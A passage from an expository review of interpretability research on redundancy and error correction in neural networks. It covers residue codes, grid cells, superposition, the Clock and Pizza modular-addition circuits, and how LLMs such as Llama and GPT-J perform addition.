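An observer who saw only the modulo-3 unit might well call it a heuristic. It gives the same output for 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14, so that output narrows 15 possibilities to five. Taken as a guess at the stored number, the unit's output would be right only for 0, 1 and 2. The modulo-7 unit would be right for 0 to 6, and the modulo-11 unit for 0 to 10. The units would look like separate rules that work on different but overlapping sets of inputs, as the bag-of-heuristics view predicts.

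Yet every unit follows the same procedure of dividing by its modulus and keeping the remainder. If parts that run one procedure with different parameters count as copies, then these units are copies, with the modulus as the parameter. The units can also do arithmetic without exchanging information. To add 8 to 5, which is stored as (2, 0, 5, 5), each unit adds its remainders for the two numbers and divides again, which gives (1, 3, 6, 2), the code for 13. Small networks trained on modular addition learn a similar scheme. To recognize such a scheme, an observer has to compare several units and find out how a later stage combines them.

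### Grid cells as a residue code

The brain may contain a code of this kind. Grid cells, in the medial entorhinal cortex, each fire when an animal is at any of many places arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern. Cells with the same spacing indicate where the animal is within one repeat of the pattern, but not which repeat it is in. If the spacing were 3 metres along a straight track, they would respond identically at 2, 5 and 8 metres, which all leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Cells with other spacings can resolve the ambiguity.

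Fiete et al. (2008) showed that although each pattern in this apparently wasteful arrangement repeats every 1 to 10 metres or so, several patterns together can represent positions unambiguously over vastly greater distances. They suggested that a foraging rat needs only part of this range and could use the rest for error correction, like the unused numbers above 14 in the example.

Sreenivasan and Fiete developed the proposal in 2011. They calculated how accurately an ideal observer could work out an animal's location from noisy grid cells, and found that the grid cell code was far more precise than known sensory and motor codes. They also found that a simple neural network could correct the code's errors. These theoretical results show that error correction by grid cells is feasible, but not that it happens in the brain.

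Wei et al. interpret the grid code differently, as an analogue of the decimal system with a quantity related to Euler's number in place of 10. The digits of a decimal number cannot replace each other, so if the first digit of 47 is lost, the number can't be distinguished from 17 or 87. If grid cells work this way, their different spacings provide much less protection than a residue code would.

Experiments on animals also show that grid cells need external cues to correct their errors. Neuroscience News' *Grid Cells Help Mice Mentally Map Their Location in the Dark* reports a 2015 finding by Giocomo and colleagues that these errors build up with time and distance travelled, and that encounters with the boundaries of the enclosure correct them. A residue code could not prevent this buildup if every group of cells drifted by the same distance. Adding 1 to every remainder of 8 gives (0, 4, 2,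 9), which is the correct code for 9, so comparing the remainders would not reveal the mistake.

### Murfet's argument that learning favours error correction

Engineers choose their error-correcting codes, but a neural network has one only if training produces it. Daniel Murfet argued in *Simple versus Short* that learning can favour programs that correct their own errors, and *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) worked out the argument in detail.

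It relies on singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same predictions. A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to parameter settings and revises them as data arrive. Suppose that two solutions fit the data equally well. After $n$ examples, the ratio of the probabilities that the learner assigns to their neighbourhoods is roughly

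$$\frac{P_1}{P_2} \approx n^{\lambda_2 - \lambda_1},$$

leaving out factors that change more slowly. Here $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, and the solution with the lower coefficient is favoured more and more as data accumulate. If the coefficients differ by one half, 10,000 examples favour the lower one by a factor of about 100.

The coefficient is low when many settings near the solution work almost as well. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, whose distance from the solution is $w$. If the loss is $w^2$, it stays below 0.0001 within 0.01 of the solution, and the coefficient is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, it stays below 0.0001 within 0.1 of the solution, and the coefficient is 1/4.

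Murfet and Troiani apply this to Turing machines, idealized computers that follow a table of instructions. A second machine reads the table and carries out the instructions, with a small probability $w$ of misreading an entry each time. These misreading probabilities are the parameters, which makes ordinary programs points in a continuous space. If one misreading is enough to spoil the answer, the probability of a wrong answer is roughly proportional to $w$. The loss behaves like the square of that probability, so it grows as $w^2$. If the program can correct any $C$ misreadings in a run, a wrong answer takes at least $C+1$ of them, and the loss grows no faster than $w^{2(C+1)}$. For a program with $d$ possible kinds of misreading, this gives

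$$\lambda \le \frac{d}{2(C+1)}.$$

The ability to correct one error halves the upper limit on $\lambda$.

Their worked example is a machine that decides whether a string contains the letter A. Its table allows 30 kinds of misreading. In a two-step run on strings of one or two letters, 24 of the 30 never change the answer if they happen only once, so the limit for those 24 is 6 instead of 12. But the machine has no copies and no voting step. These misreadings are harmless mostly because the affected instruction, or the symbol it writes, makes no difference in such short runs. A low learning coefficient reflects insensitivity to errors, whatever causes that insensitivity, so even a strong preference for low coefficients would not be a preference for copies.

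The theorem also applies only to a chosen set of allowed misreadings. It does not determine the coefficient on the full parameter space, because a mistake in the last step of a run can spoil the answer with no later step to correct it. It gives only an upper limit, and a program that corrects nothing could still have a low coefficient for other reasons. Adding a correction mechanism can also add instructions, which may raise the coefficient.

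The theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner with a great deal of data, and its relation to ordinary neural network training is not understood. Murfet wrote that nobody knew whether such training is biased toward run-time error correction, and suggested backup heads in transformers as a possible example.

The source of the errors also differs. In the Turing machine model, each reading of an entry is drawn independently, so running a program three times and taking a majority vote can protect against errors. A network's weights stay the same throughout a run, so using them three times would repeat any error in them, just as the Shuttle's four primary computers would have repeated a mistake in their software. A network would need several sets of weights to benefit from a vote.

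### Copies as protection against interference

Murfet's model assumes noise from outside the program, but a network can also generate noise by using the same neurons for many jobs. A network holds features in superposition when it represents more of them than it has dimensions, using directions that overlap. A feature here is a property of the input, such as whether the text is in French. The overlap does little harm if only a few features are active at a time. In computation in superposition, a layer also computes more functions than it has neurons.

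In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues designed a network that detects whether both features in each pair are active. As the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are active. To check a pair, a later stage averages all the neurons connected to both features. Some of these neurons may be firing because of another pair, but most will not be. Like Hamming's checks, the neurons compute different things but all follow one rule.

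Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel extended the idea from pairs to whole small networks in *Circuits in Superposition*. They wanted to fit many small networks into one large network with fewer neurons than the small ones have in total. If only one neuron in the large network represented each neuron in a small network, two small networks that shared a neuron would disrupt each other whenever both were active. Bushnaq and Mendel therefore represented each small-network neuron with many neurons in the large network and averaged them. Each neuron in the large network then serves even more small networks, but a misfiring neuron has only a small effect on the average.

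Their calculation of how errors pass from layer to layer was wrong, and a 2025 sequel, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, corrected it. It also clarified what the copies achieve. Let each small network have $d$ neurons per layer, let the large network have $D$, and let $S$ large neurons represent each small one. The design allows two small neurons from different networks to share at most one large neuron. The probability that they share one is about $S^2 d/D$, and a signal that leaks through it shrinks to $1/S$ of its size in the average. The mean squared error from one other active network is therefore

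$$\frac{S^2 d}{D} \times \frac{1}{S^2} = \frac{d}{D},$$

which does not depend on $S$. With $d = 4$ and $D = 1{,}000$, a single representative gives a 0.4% chance of an error as large as the signal. Five give a 10% chance of an error one fifth as large. The mean squared error is 0.004 either way.

So copies limit the worst errors but don't change the average error. The sequel's design controls average noise with the flat part of the ReLU, a function that outputs zero for any negative input. When a small network is inactive, its neurons' inputs stay far enough below zero that a little leakage has no effect. Without a mechanism like this, the errors would grow from layer to layer and overwhelm the signal.

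The large neurons that represent one small neuron are copies in the sense that they all carry the same signal. But each is also used by a different set of other small networks, and it misfires when those are active. The copies can therefore fail systematically on different inputs, which makes them easy to mistake for distinct heuristics.

Both posts describe networks with designed weights and prove nothing about training. They assume that few small networks are active at once and that inactive ones tolerate noise, and the sequel's calculation also assumes that the small networks' weights are uncorrelated. *Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tested the design with hand-set weights and found that it works but holds few small networks. With $D = 1{,}000$ and $d = 4$, errors already made it difficult to fit about 500. The theoretical limit grows as $D^2/d^2$, which is 62,500 for these sizes if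 constant and logarithmic factors are ignored. Bushnaq, one of the researchers, doubted that any real model comes close to the limit. In early attempts to take apart models such as GPT-2 small, he rarely found more circuit pieces than a layer has neurons. If real networks are that far below the limit, they have less interference to suppress and less need for copies.

### Error correction in trained networks

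Training can produce a code of this kind in a very small network. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 inputs, about two of which were active at a time. When training minimized the usual squared error, the network learned half of the inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. When training minimized the fourth power of the error, the network learned all 100 about equally well. Each input then activated 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron responded to 10 to 12 inputs.

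To test whether these sets of neurons identify the inputs, the researchers moved the activity produced by one input onto another input's neurons. In every pair they tested, the strongest output was the one for the second input. The fourth power penalizes large errors much more than squaring does, so it makes sense that this training produced redundancy, which protects against the worst errors. However, the network has only one layer of neurons, so it never has to stop errors from accumulating across layers.

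A network trained on an earlier version of the task seemed to compute in superposition, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced its advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs, and the advantage disappeared without the mixing. Training also does not always reproduce the designed solutions. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a network trained to detect pairs of features, while the designed networks generally rely on sparse connections.

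Other small networks support the idea of copies more directly. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) found that networks trained on logical formulas represent a feature as a code over several neurons and carry out the computation separately on each one. A footnote to *Circuits in Superposition 2* describes preliminary experiments in which circuits spread densely over a layer's neurons, but each used only a few once noise was added to the inputs. This fits the claim that noise shapes how a network assigns its neurons, though using few neurons is not the same as holding several copies.

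The evidence from large language models is indirect. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim altered the residual stream at an early layer of six models and measured the effect near the end. Small alterations had almost no effect, as if later layers had removed them. A network that corrects errors should remove meaningless alterations more readily than ones that resemble real features, so the researchers compared directions that probably correspond to features, such as gender or wealth, with mixtures of two such directions. They summarized the comparison with an exponent $p$, which is 2 when the model is no more sensitive to the pure directions than to their mixtures, and above 2 when it is more sensitive to the pure ones.

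The median $p$ was about 2.3 for feature directions in the main model, Gemma-2-9B, and close to 2 for random directions. The other five models also gave values above 2 for feature directions. At 2.3, an equal mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a pure direction to have the same effect. The true value may be higher, because imperfect guesses at the features would pull $p$ towards 2, as happened in a toy model whose features the researchers knew. The researchers also acknowledge that the models may have learned a general robustness to small changes. Even if the models do correct errors, they need not use copies, since the flat part of a ReLU can remove small errors within a single neuron.

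## Small networks trained on modular addition

Modular addition adds two numbers $a$ and $b$, each from 0 to $n-1$, and takes the remainder when the sum is divided by the modulus $n$. Clocks work this way, so three hours after 10 is 1. Small networks learn this task perfectly, using several parallel parts that resemble the units of a residue code. Researchers have worked out in detail what those parts do, so they can check whether parts that do the same job use the same method.

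### Adding angles at several frequencies

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and tested it on the rest.

The network places the numbers on circles. On a circle of frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/n$ and $n$ is the modulus. With frequency 1 the numbers go round in order, and with frequency 5 each number is five places further round than the one before.

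1. It looks up the coordinates of both inputs, which are the cosine and sine of $w_k a$ and of $w_k b$.
2. It multiplies and combines these to get the coordinates of the summed angle. For example, the summed angle's cosine is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines.
3. It gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is correct.

The network then adds each candidate's scores across all frequencies to get that candidate's logit. The main network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in its logits. A single frequency explained most of the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons, so each frequency had its own group of neurons. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same use of trigonometric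 identities in an image-generating network that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

### What survives the loss of a frequency

If a network adds modulo 13 using frequencies 1 and 5 with equal weight, a candidate answer's score depends only on its distance from the correct answer around the circle, in either direction.

| Distance from the right answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
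| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.885 | −0.749 | 0.137 |
| 2 | 0.568 | 0.121 | 0.689 |
| 3 | 0.121 | 0.568 | 0.689 |
| 4 | −0.355 | −0.971 | −1.326 |
| 5 | −0.749 | 0.885 | 0.137 |
| 6 | −0.971 | −0.355 | −1.326 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the next-highest answers score 0.885. With both frequencies, the right answer scores 2 and the next-highest answers score 0.689, so its lead grows from 0.115 to 1.311. If we remove either frequency, the right answer still comes first, but a small error could change the result.

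The two frequencies are therefore redundant but also complementary. If the right answer is 10, frequency 1 scores 9 and 11 almost as high, and frequency 5 scores 2 and 5 almost as high. Each frequency gives low scores to the wrong answers that the other scores highly.

The ablations by Nanda and colleagues are consistent with this. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits clearly raised the loss, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. The loss depends on the size of the right answer's lead as well as on whether it comes first, so removing a frequency can raise the loss even when the remaining ones still give the right answer. A single frequency also gives a much smaller lead at this modulus, about 0.0015 when the right answer scores 1.

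Earlier in training, the same network used a quite different method. In the first 1,400 passes through the training data, it memorized the answers, which worked on the training pairs but failed on the rest. The circles formed over the next 8,000 passes, while the memorized answers still contributed. The researchers distinguished the two methods by removing the five frequencies and measuring the loss on the training pairs. This loss increased as the network came to rely on the circles. Finally, the memorized answers faded. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, because the circles did the same job with smaller weights.

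For a time, this network had the kind of redundancy that premise 3 of the argument from redundancy describes, with different methods giving the same answers. Testing the network on unseen pairs reveals the difference between the methods, because memorized answers don't help there.

### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that networks can learn different algorithms for modular addition. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and called the procedure described above the Clock. Its second step requires multiplication, which attention can provide. When they fixed the attention so that it treated every position alike, the network still learned the task, but by a procedure they called the Pizza.

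1. The network places $a$ and $b$ on a circle, as in the Clock.
2. It takes the midpoint between them. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on $a+b$, so each answer has its own pair of opposite "slices" of the disc.
3. It converts the direction of that line into the angle for $a+b$. This requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute, and uses the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$.
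4. It gives each candidate $c$ the score $|\cos (w_k(a-b)/2)| \cos w_k(a+b-c)$.

The extra factor in the score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which makes a Pizza circle, unlike a Clock circle, unreliable when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10.

Pizza circles of different frequencies are weak on different inputs. With modulus 13, a circle of frequency 1 is weakest when the inputs differ by 6 or 7, where it gives the right answer a score of only 0.121. A circle of frequency 5 gives it a score of 0.568 on those inputs, but is weakest when they differ by 4 or 9. Each circle is reliable on only some inputs, like a heuristic, but both follow the same rule with different values of the frequency $k$.

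Zhong and colleagues tested this by restricting a Pizza network to one circle at a time. With only its first circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between $a$ and $b$. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, though the paper elsewhere gives 99.7% for the three main circles. The researchers describe this as error correction by several variants of an algorithm running in parallel.

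The same network also contained something closer to a distinct heuristic. Each main circle had a partner circle with twice the frequency, where numbers nearly opposite on the main circle lay close together. The partners used the midpoint directly, without taking absolute values, and reversed the sign of the score. This rule works for inputs that are opposite on the main circle but gives the wrong sign for inputs that are close together there. The three partners alone got 16.7% of sums right, and removing them from the trained network lowered its accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. In a network early in training, removing a partner circle lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. The researchers suggest that partners form early to compensate for the main circles' weakness and that weight decay later makes them unimportant.

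The researchers used two measures to distinguish Clocks from Pizzas. Distance irrelevance is low when the right answer's score depends on $a-b$, as it does in a Pizza. It was 0.17 in their main network with fixed attention and 0.85 in the one with ordinary attention. Gradient symmetricity is high when a score responds in the same way to small changes in either input. It was 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the other. As the researchers increased the strength of attention from none to full, networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks switched at a higher attention strength, and one very wide network learned a Pizza even with full attention.

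There is stronger evidence that one trained network can run several Pizzas than that it can run both a Clock and a Pizza. Some networks had intermediate measurements, and the researchers suggest that some of their circles may work as Clocks and others as Pizzas. They also saw a Pizza-like pattern early in the training of a network with full attention, but it gradually disappeared.

### The dispute over permutation groups

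A similar disagreement arose over networks that learn to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering objects. Permutations and modular addition both form groups, which are sets of operations where doing one and then another always equals a single operation in the set.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. It uses representations, which assign a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one operation after the other. The network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and then multiplies the product by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate answer $c$. The candidate's score is the sum of the resulting matrix's diagonal entries, which is highest for the right answer. In modular addition, each frequency $w_k$ corresponds to a separate representation whose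 matrices are rotations. The score is then $2\cos w_k(a+b-c)$, so the Clock is a special case.

The paper's main network combined the 120 permutations of five objects and used two representations. One assigns a 4-by-4 matrix to each permutation and can tell all 120 apart. The other, the sign, records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, so it can only narrow the candidates to 60. Removing the matrix representation from the neurons raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, well above the 4.8 expected from random guessing. Removing the sign raised it only to 0.0009. Both representations follow the same procedure, but the sign is a poorer substitute for the matrices than the matrices are for the sign.

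Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained on seven groups all fitted the algorithm, though random differences in training changed which representations they used and how many.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reached a different conclusion about networks trained on permutations of five and six objects. They found circuits based on cosets and tested this account with ablations and interchange interventions. A coset is a shifted copy of a smaller group inside the group, such as the set of all permutations that move object 3 to first place. If $b$ moves object 3 to second place, and $a$ moves whatever is in second place to first, then doing $b$ and then $a$ moves object 3 to first place. A network could use facts like this to work out which cosets contain the answer, without multiplying matrices.

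The two accounts overlap more than the dispute suggests. The 4-by-4 matrices come from a 5-by-5 table that records where each object goes, and each entry shows whether the permutation belongs to a particular coset. A neuron that detects such a coset therefore also responds to part of a representation.

The disagreement is about how the network combines its inputs, the step that Chughtai and colleagues explained least well. The matrix for the combined permutation accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the neurons that used the larger representation, although it was the only component that affected performance.

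### Approximate cosets and remapping

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) uses cosets to argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm. In modular addition, a coset is a set of evenly spaced numbers. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, a neuron's response repeats every six numbers, so it responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and the rest of that coset. Most frequencies do not divide the modulus evenly, but neurons with those frequencies still respond similarly to certain numbers. The paper calls such a set of numbers an approximate coset.

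When the frequency and the modulus $n$ share no factor, we find an approximate coset using a step size $d$, the number that gives 1 modulo $n$ when multiplied by the frequency. For frequency 5 and modulus 13, $d = 8$, because $5 \times 8 = 40 = 3 \times 13 + 1$. We start at the number to which the neuron responds most and take steps of 8 in both directions. A neuron that responds most to 0 responds almost as strongly to 8 and 5, less to 3 and 10, and weakly to 11 and 2. These seven numbers form an approximate coset. The wave is negative at the other six, where a ReLU neuron outputs zero.

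Remapping relabels the numbers using the same step size. If we list them in steps of 8, as 0, 8, 3, 11 and so on, the frequency-5 wave becomes a frequency-1 wave. This is why the frequency-5 column in the table of scores above has the same values as the frequency-1 column in a different order. When McCracken and colleagues remapped neurons from an MLP, a Pizza network and a Clock network, all three produced nearly the same curve.

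The relabelling also preserves addition, because $5(a+b) = 5a + 5b$ modulo 13. An ideal circuit of frequency 5 therefore treats the original numbers exactly as a circuit of frequency 1 treats the relabelled ones. The two circuits are copies that differ only in their frequency parameter, so modular addition is a counterexample to premise 3, one produced by training rather than designed by an engineer.

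An unsuitable labelling can also make a familiar algorithm look new. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that networks that learn modular multiplication use only a few frequencies when each number is written as a power of a fixed base. Without this relabelling, they seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a different method from addition. The networks turn multiplication into addition of exponents, which they carry out by adding angles. Modulo 13, for example, 3 is $2^4$ and 5 is $2^9$. Adding the exponents modulo 12 gives 1, so $3 \times 5$ is $2^1 = 2$ modulo 13.

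McCracken and colleagues call their general algorithm the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, after the theorem used to recover a number from its remainders in a residue code. Each frequency picks out approximate cosets that contain the answer, and adding the scores identifies the number that belongs to all of them. In the modulus-13 example, frequency 1 groups 10 with 9 and 11, frequency 5 groups it with 2 and 5, and only 10 is in both groups.

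To test the account, they trained networks with one to four layers under many combinations of settings and replaced the neurons' activity with fitted waves. Accuracy stayed at 100% over a large range of settings. The deeper layers of transformers also needed waves in $a+b$, the kind the Clock computes.

Networks were expected to prefer frequencies that give exact cosets. They did at modulus 66, but about 100,000 training runs at modulus 91, which is $7 \times 13$, showed no such preference.

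### How many frequencies a network needs

Suppose that a network gives equal weight to $m$ frequencies chosen at random. According to Theorem 4.7 of McCracken and colleagues, the right answer leads every other candidate by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For $n = 59$, a probability of $\rho = 0.9$ and a lead of $\delta = 0.25$, this gives

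$$m > \frac{8.155 + 3.219}{2.531 - 1} = 7.43,$$

so eight frequencies are enough. The right answer then scores 8, and there is at least a 90% chance that every other candidate scores below 6. The requirement grows slowly, since doubling the modulus adds only about 0.9 to the limit. The proof is a heuristic one that approximates each cosine by a parabola, so the exact numbers are only a guide.

The number of frequencies in trained Clock networks, Pizza networks and MLPs grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus $n$. But one-layer MLPs without a learned embedding used about $n/2$ frequencies, or 29 for $n = 59$. The researchers do not know what causes the difference.

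The frequencies in a trained network are not independent of each other either. At modulus 91, networks that used frequency 2 were less likely to use 1 or 4. This makes sense because a frequency and its double give high scores to similar wrong answers. With modulus 13, the highest-scoring wrong answer would score 1.454 out of 2 using frequencies 1 and 2, compared with 0.689 using frequencies 1 and 5. Training seems to favour copies that tend to make different mistakes, whereas Knight and Leveson's programmers often wrote programs that failed on the same inputs.

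Deeper networks used fewer frequencies and still had a lower loss. McCracken and colleagues suggest that later layers repeat the first layer's computation and so act as an error-correcting code, but they have not proved this.

### The geometry of trained networks

Several of the same researchers returned to the dispute in December 2025 and argued that the Clock does not arise naturally. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, start from the finding that the input to a first-layer neuron is close to

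$$\cos(w_k a + \phi_L) + \cos(w_k b + \phi_R),$$

where the phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ shift the two waves. They considered all the neurons of one frequency together. If each neuron has equal phases for its two inputs, the group's activity forms a flat disc, which matches the Pizza's midpoints. If the two phases vary independently, it forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case produces the circle that the Clock predicts for this stage.

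They compared four types of network trained to add modulo 59. Two were transformers, one with fixed attention (the Pizza type) and one with learned attention (the Clock type). The other two were MLPs. One received the sum of the two inputs' coordinates, and the other received both sets of coordinates side by side. They trained 703 networks in all according to the main text, but 703 of each type according to the appendix.

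For each neuron, they recorded the input pair that activated it most, which lies on the line $a=b$ if the phases match. They then compared the distributions of these pairs across the types using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions and increases as they differ more. They also applied maximum mean discrepancy to the two measures that Zhong and colleagues had used.

| Measure | Fixed vs learned attention | Summed vs side-by-side MLP |
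|---|---|---|
| Inputs that activate a neuron most | 0.034 | 0.289 |
| Distance of those inputs from the line $a=b$ | 0.071 | 0.951 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.208 | 1.249 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.775 | 1.347 |

The two transformers are very similar by the measures based on phases, and the shapes of their layers' activity also agree. The researchers counted the loops and enclosed spaces in the activity of each layer in 100 networks of each type at each of three depths. Both types of transformer usually had a disc in the first layer and a disc or circle afterwards, whereas the side-by-side MLP started with a torus. The researchers also examined the network that Zhong and colleagues published as their example of a Clock, and found that one of its groups of neurons also formed a disc, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variation.

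The paper describes the distance in gradient symmetricity between the two transformers as small, but its table labels 0.775 a very strong difference. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the measure only detects whether the phases match, but mismatched phases are a real difference in how a network treats its inputs. A few neurons in the networks with learned attention also carried the wave in $a+b$ that the Clock computes. The evidence that the transformers share a common structure in the first layer, with some differences in degree, is stronger than the evidence that they are the same throughout.

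### One algorithm or a coarse description

The case for copies is strongest within a single network. Remapping shows that ideal circuits of different frequencies do the same thing to relabelled numbers, and most neurons in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied were close to ideal waves. One group of neurons could instead have held memorized answers, which would have weakened the case. The argument holds whether the circuits are all Clocks or all Pizzas, so it does not depend on the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

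It is harder to settle whether different types of network share an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two breadth-first search programs that store their data differently. (Breadth-first search explores a network of points level by level.) The analogy is inexact because correct search programs give the same results however they store their data, whereas a Pizza circle is unreliable on nearly opposite inputs and a Clock circle is not. The Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms if we describe how each circle combines its inputs, and one if we say only that the network intersects approximate cosets.

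That broader description is also very permissive. An approximate coset can extend for any number of steps, and the researchers acknowledge that any neuron with a wave-like response satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. Finding approximate cosets therefore adds little to the earlier finding that the neurons compute waves. The description excludes some methods, such as a table of memorized answers, and it led to the correct prediction that the number of frequencies would grow slowly with the modulus. But it covers both the Clock and the Pizza largely because it leaves out the step on which they differ.

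The geometry study makes a better case for unification because it measures that step directly. If trained networks rarely or never contain a pure Clock, there is less to unify, and what Zhong and colleagues saw as a change of algorithm may be a gradual change in how well the phases match.

The symmetries of addition may also explain why the parts of these networks take the same form. Hwang and Park (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* that symmetries such as $a+b = b+a$ force a network that generalizes to arrange the numbers in circles or helices. If so, modular addition is unusually likely to produce copies. Picking the right name in a sentence has no obvious symmetry of this kind, so we can't infer from these results how often training produces copies in a language model.

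## Addition in large language models

Large language models learn addition from ordinary text. Llama-3.1-8B adds two numbers up to 100 correctly about 95% of the time without writing out any steps. Researchers disagree about how it does this. One group concluded that its predecessor, Llama3-8B, relies on a bag of heuristics. Two other groups proposed a single scheme that adds angles at several periods, like the Clock in small networks. Many of the neurons involved fit both accounts.

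### Matching neurons to rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic with a general algorithm or by remembering sums from their training data. They worked mainly on Llama3-8B and repeated the study on three other models. Each prompt contained two numbers from 0 to 300, an operator and an equals sign, such as "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B treats every number up to 1,000 as one token, so it has to produce the whole answer at once.

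Experiments that swapped in states from other prompts showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. One of them activates on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. On "226 − 68", it raises the logit of the right answer, 158, along with those of about 30 wrong ones. Other neurons raise the logits of different sets of numbers that also include 158, and their contributions add up.

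To find out how many neurons behave like this, the researchers compared each one with a list of possible rules.

1. Take a rule, such as "the result is between 150 and 180", and list the prompts it covers. Let $k$ be the number of prompts on the list.
2. Rank all prompts by how strongly the neuron activates. For rules about the result, multiply the activation by the neuron's effect on the logit of the right answer.
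3. Count how many of the top $k$ prompts are on the rule's list. If more than 60% are, the neuron matches the rule.

The rules covered ranges, remainders, digit patterns (such as a 5 in the tens place), pairs of equal numbers and, for division, small sets of results. For each operator, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons matched at least one rule, and many matched several. The researchers devised the rules by looking at the neurons and estimated false matches by hand to set the threshold. The 91% therefore measures how well simple descriptions fit individual neurons, not whether the neurons work independently.

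### Removing rules and tracking them through training

Nikankin and colleagues then removed all the neurons that matched a given rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on prompts that the rule covered, and by less on other prompts. They give two reasons why the loss was only partial. First, some neurons don't activate on prompts that their rule covers. Second, there is functional redundancy, because each prompt matches several rules and other neurons still support the right answer.

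The redundancy has limits. When the researchers removed a different set of neurons for each prompt, choosing those whose rules applied to it, accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of other neurons. In the model Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the applicable neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

If a model adds by pooling rules, it might fail on prompts that too few rules cover. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong, and found that the failed prompts had more matching neurons on average. But the neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly larger on the successful prompts. This difference only weakly supports the bag of heuristics, because almost any account of addition would predict a smaller contribution when the model gets the answer wrong.

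They also examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 of training, the earliest with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final set of matching neurons built up gradually. At each earlier checkpoint, the neurons that would keep their rules to the end provided on average 79% of the heuristics' contribution, and removing neurons prompt by prompt was damaging at every checkpoint. There was therefore no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, unlike in the small network, which memorized its sums before it formed circles. However, the training record would look the same if the matching neurons were parts of a single scheme that built up gradually.

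### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed the single-scheme account. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In all three models, the residual stream represents a number $a$ approximately through nine quantities:

$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T} \ \text{ and } \ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

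The first quantity grows steadily with the number, and the other eight are coordinates on four circles. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a point, so a number's position on this circle gives its last digit. The circle with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. A line and a circle together form a helix, and the researchers also use that name for a line with several circles.

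One experiment tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by replacing its state for the first number in a sum with the nine-quantity approximation of a different number, then measuring how far the logit of the new answer rose. It rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when the complete state was inserted. An approximation using the nine directions in which the states vary most raised it by 6.13, and one using powers of $a$ raised it by 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of the information about a number that GPT-J needs to add it.

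According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J then follows a version of the Clock.

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last position.
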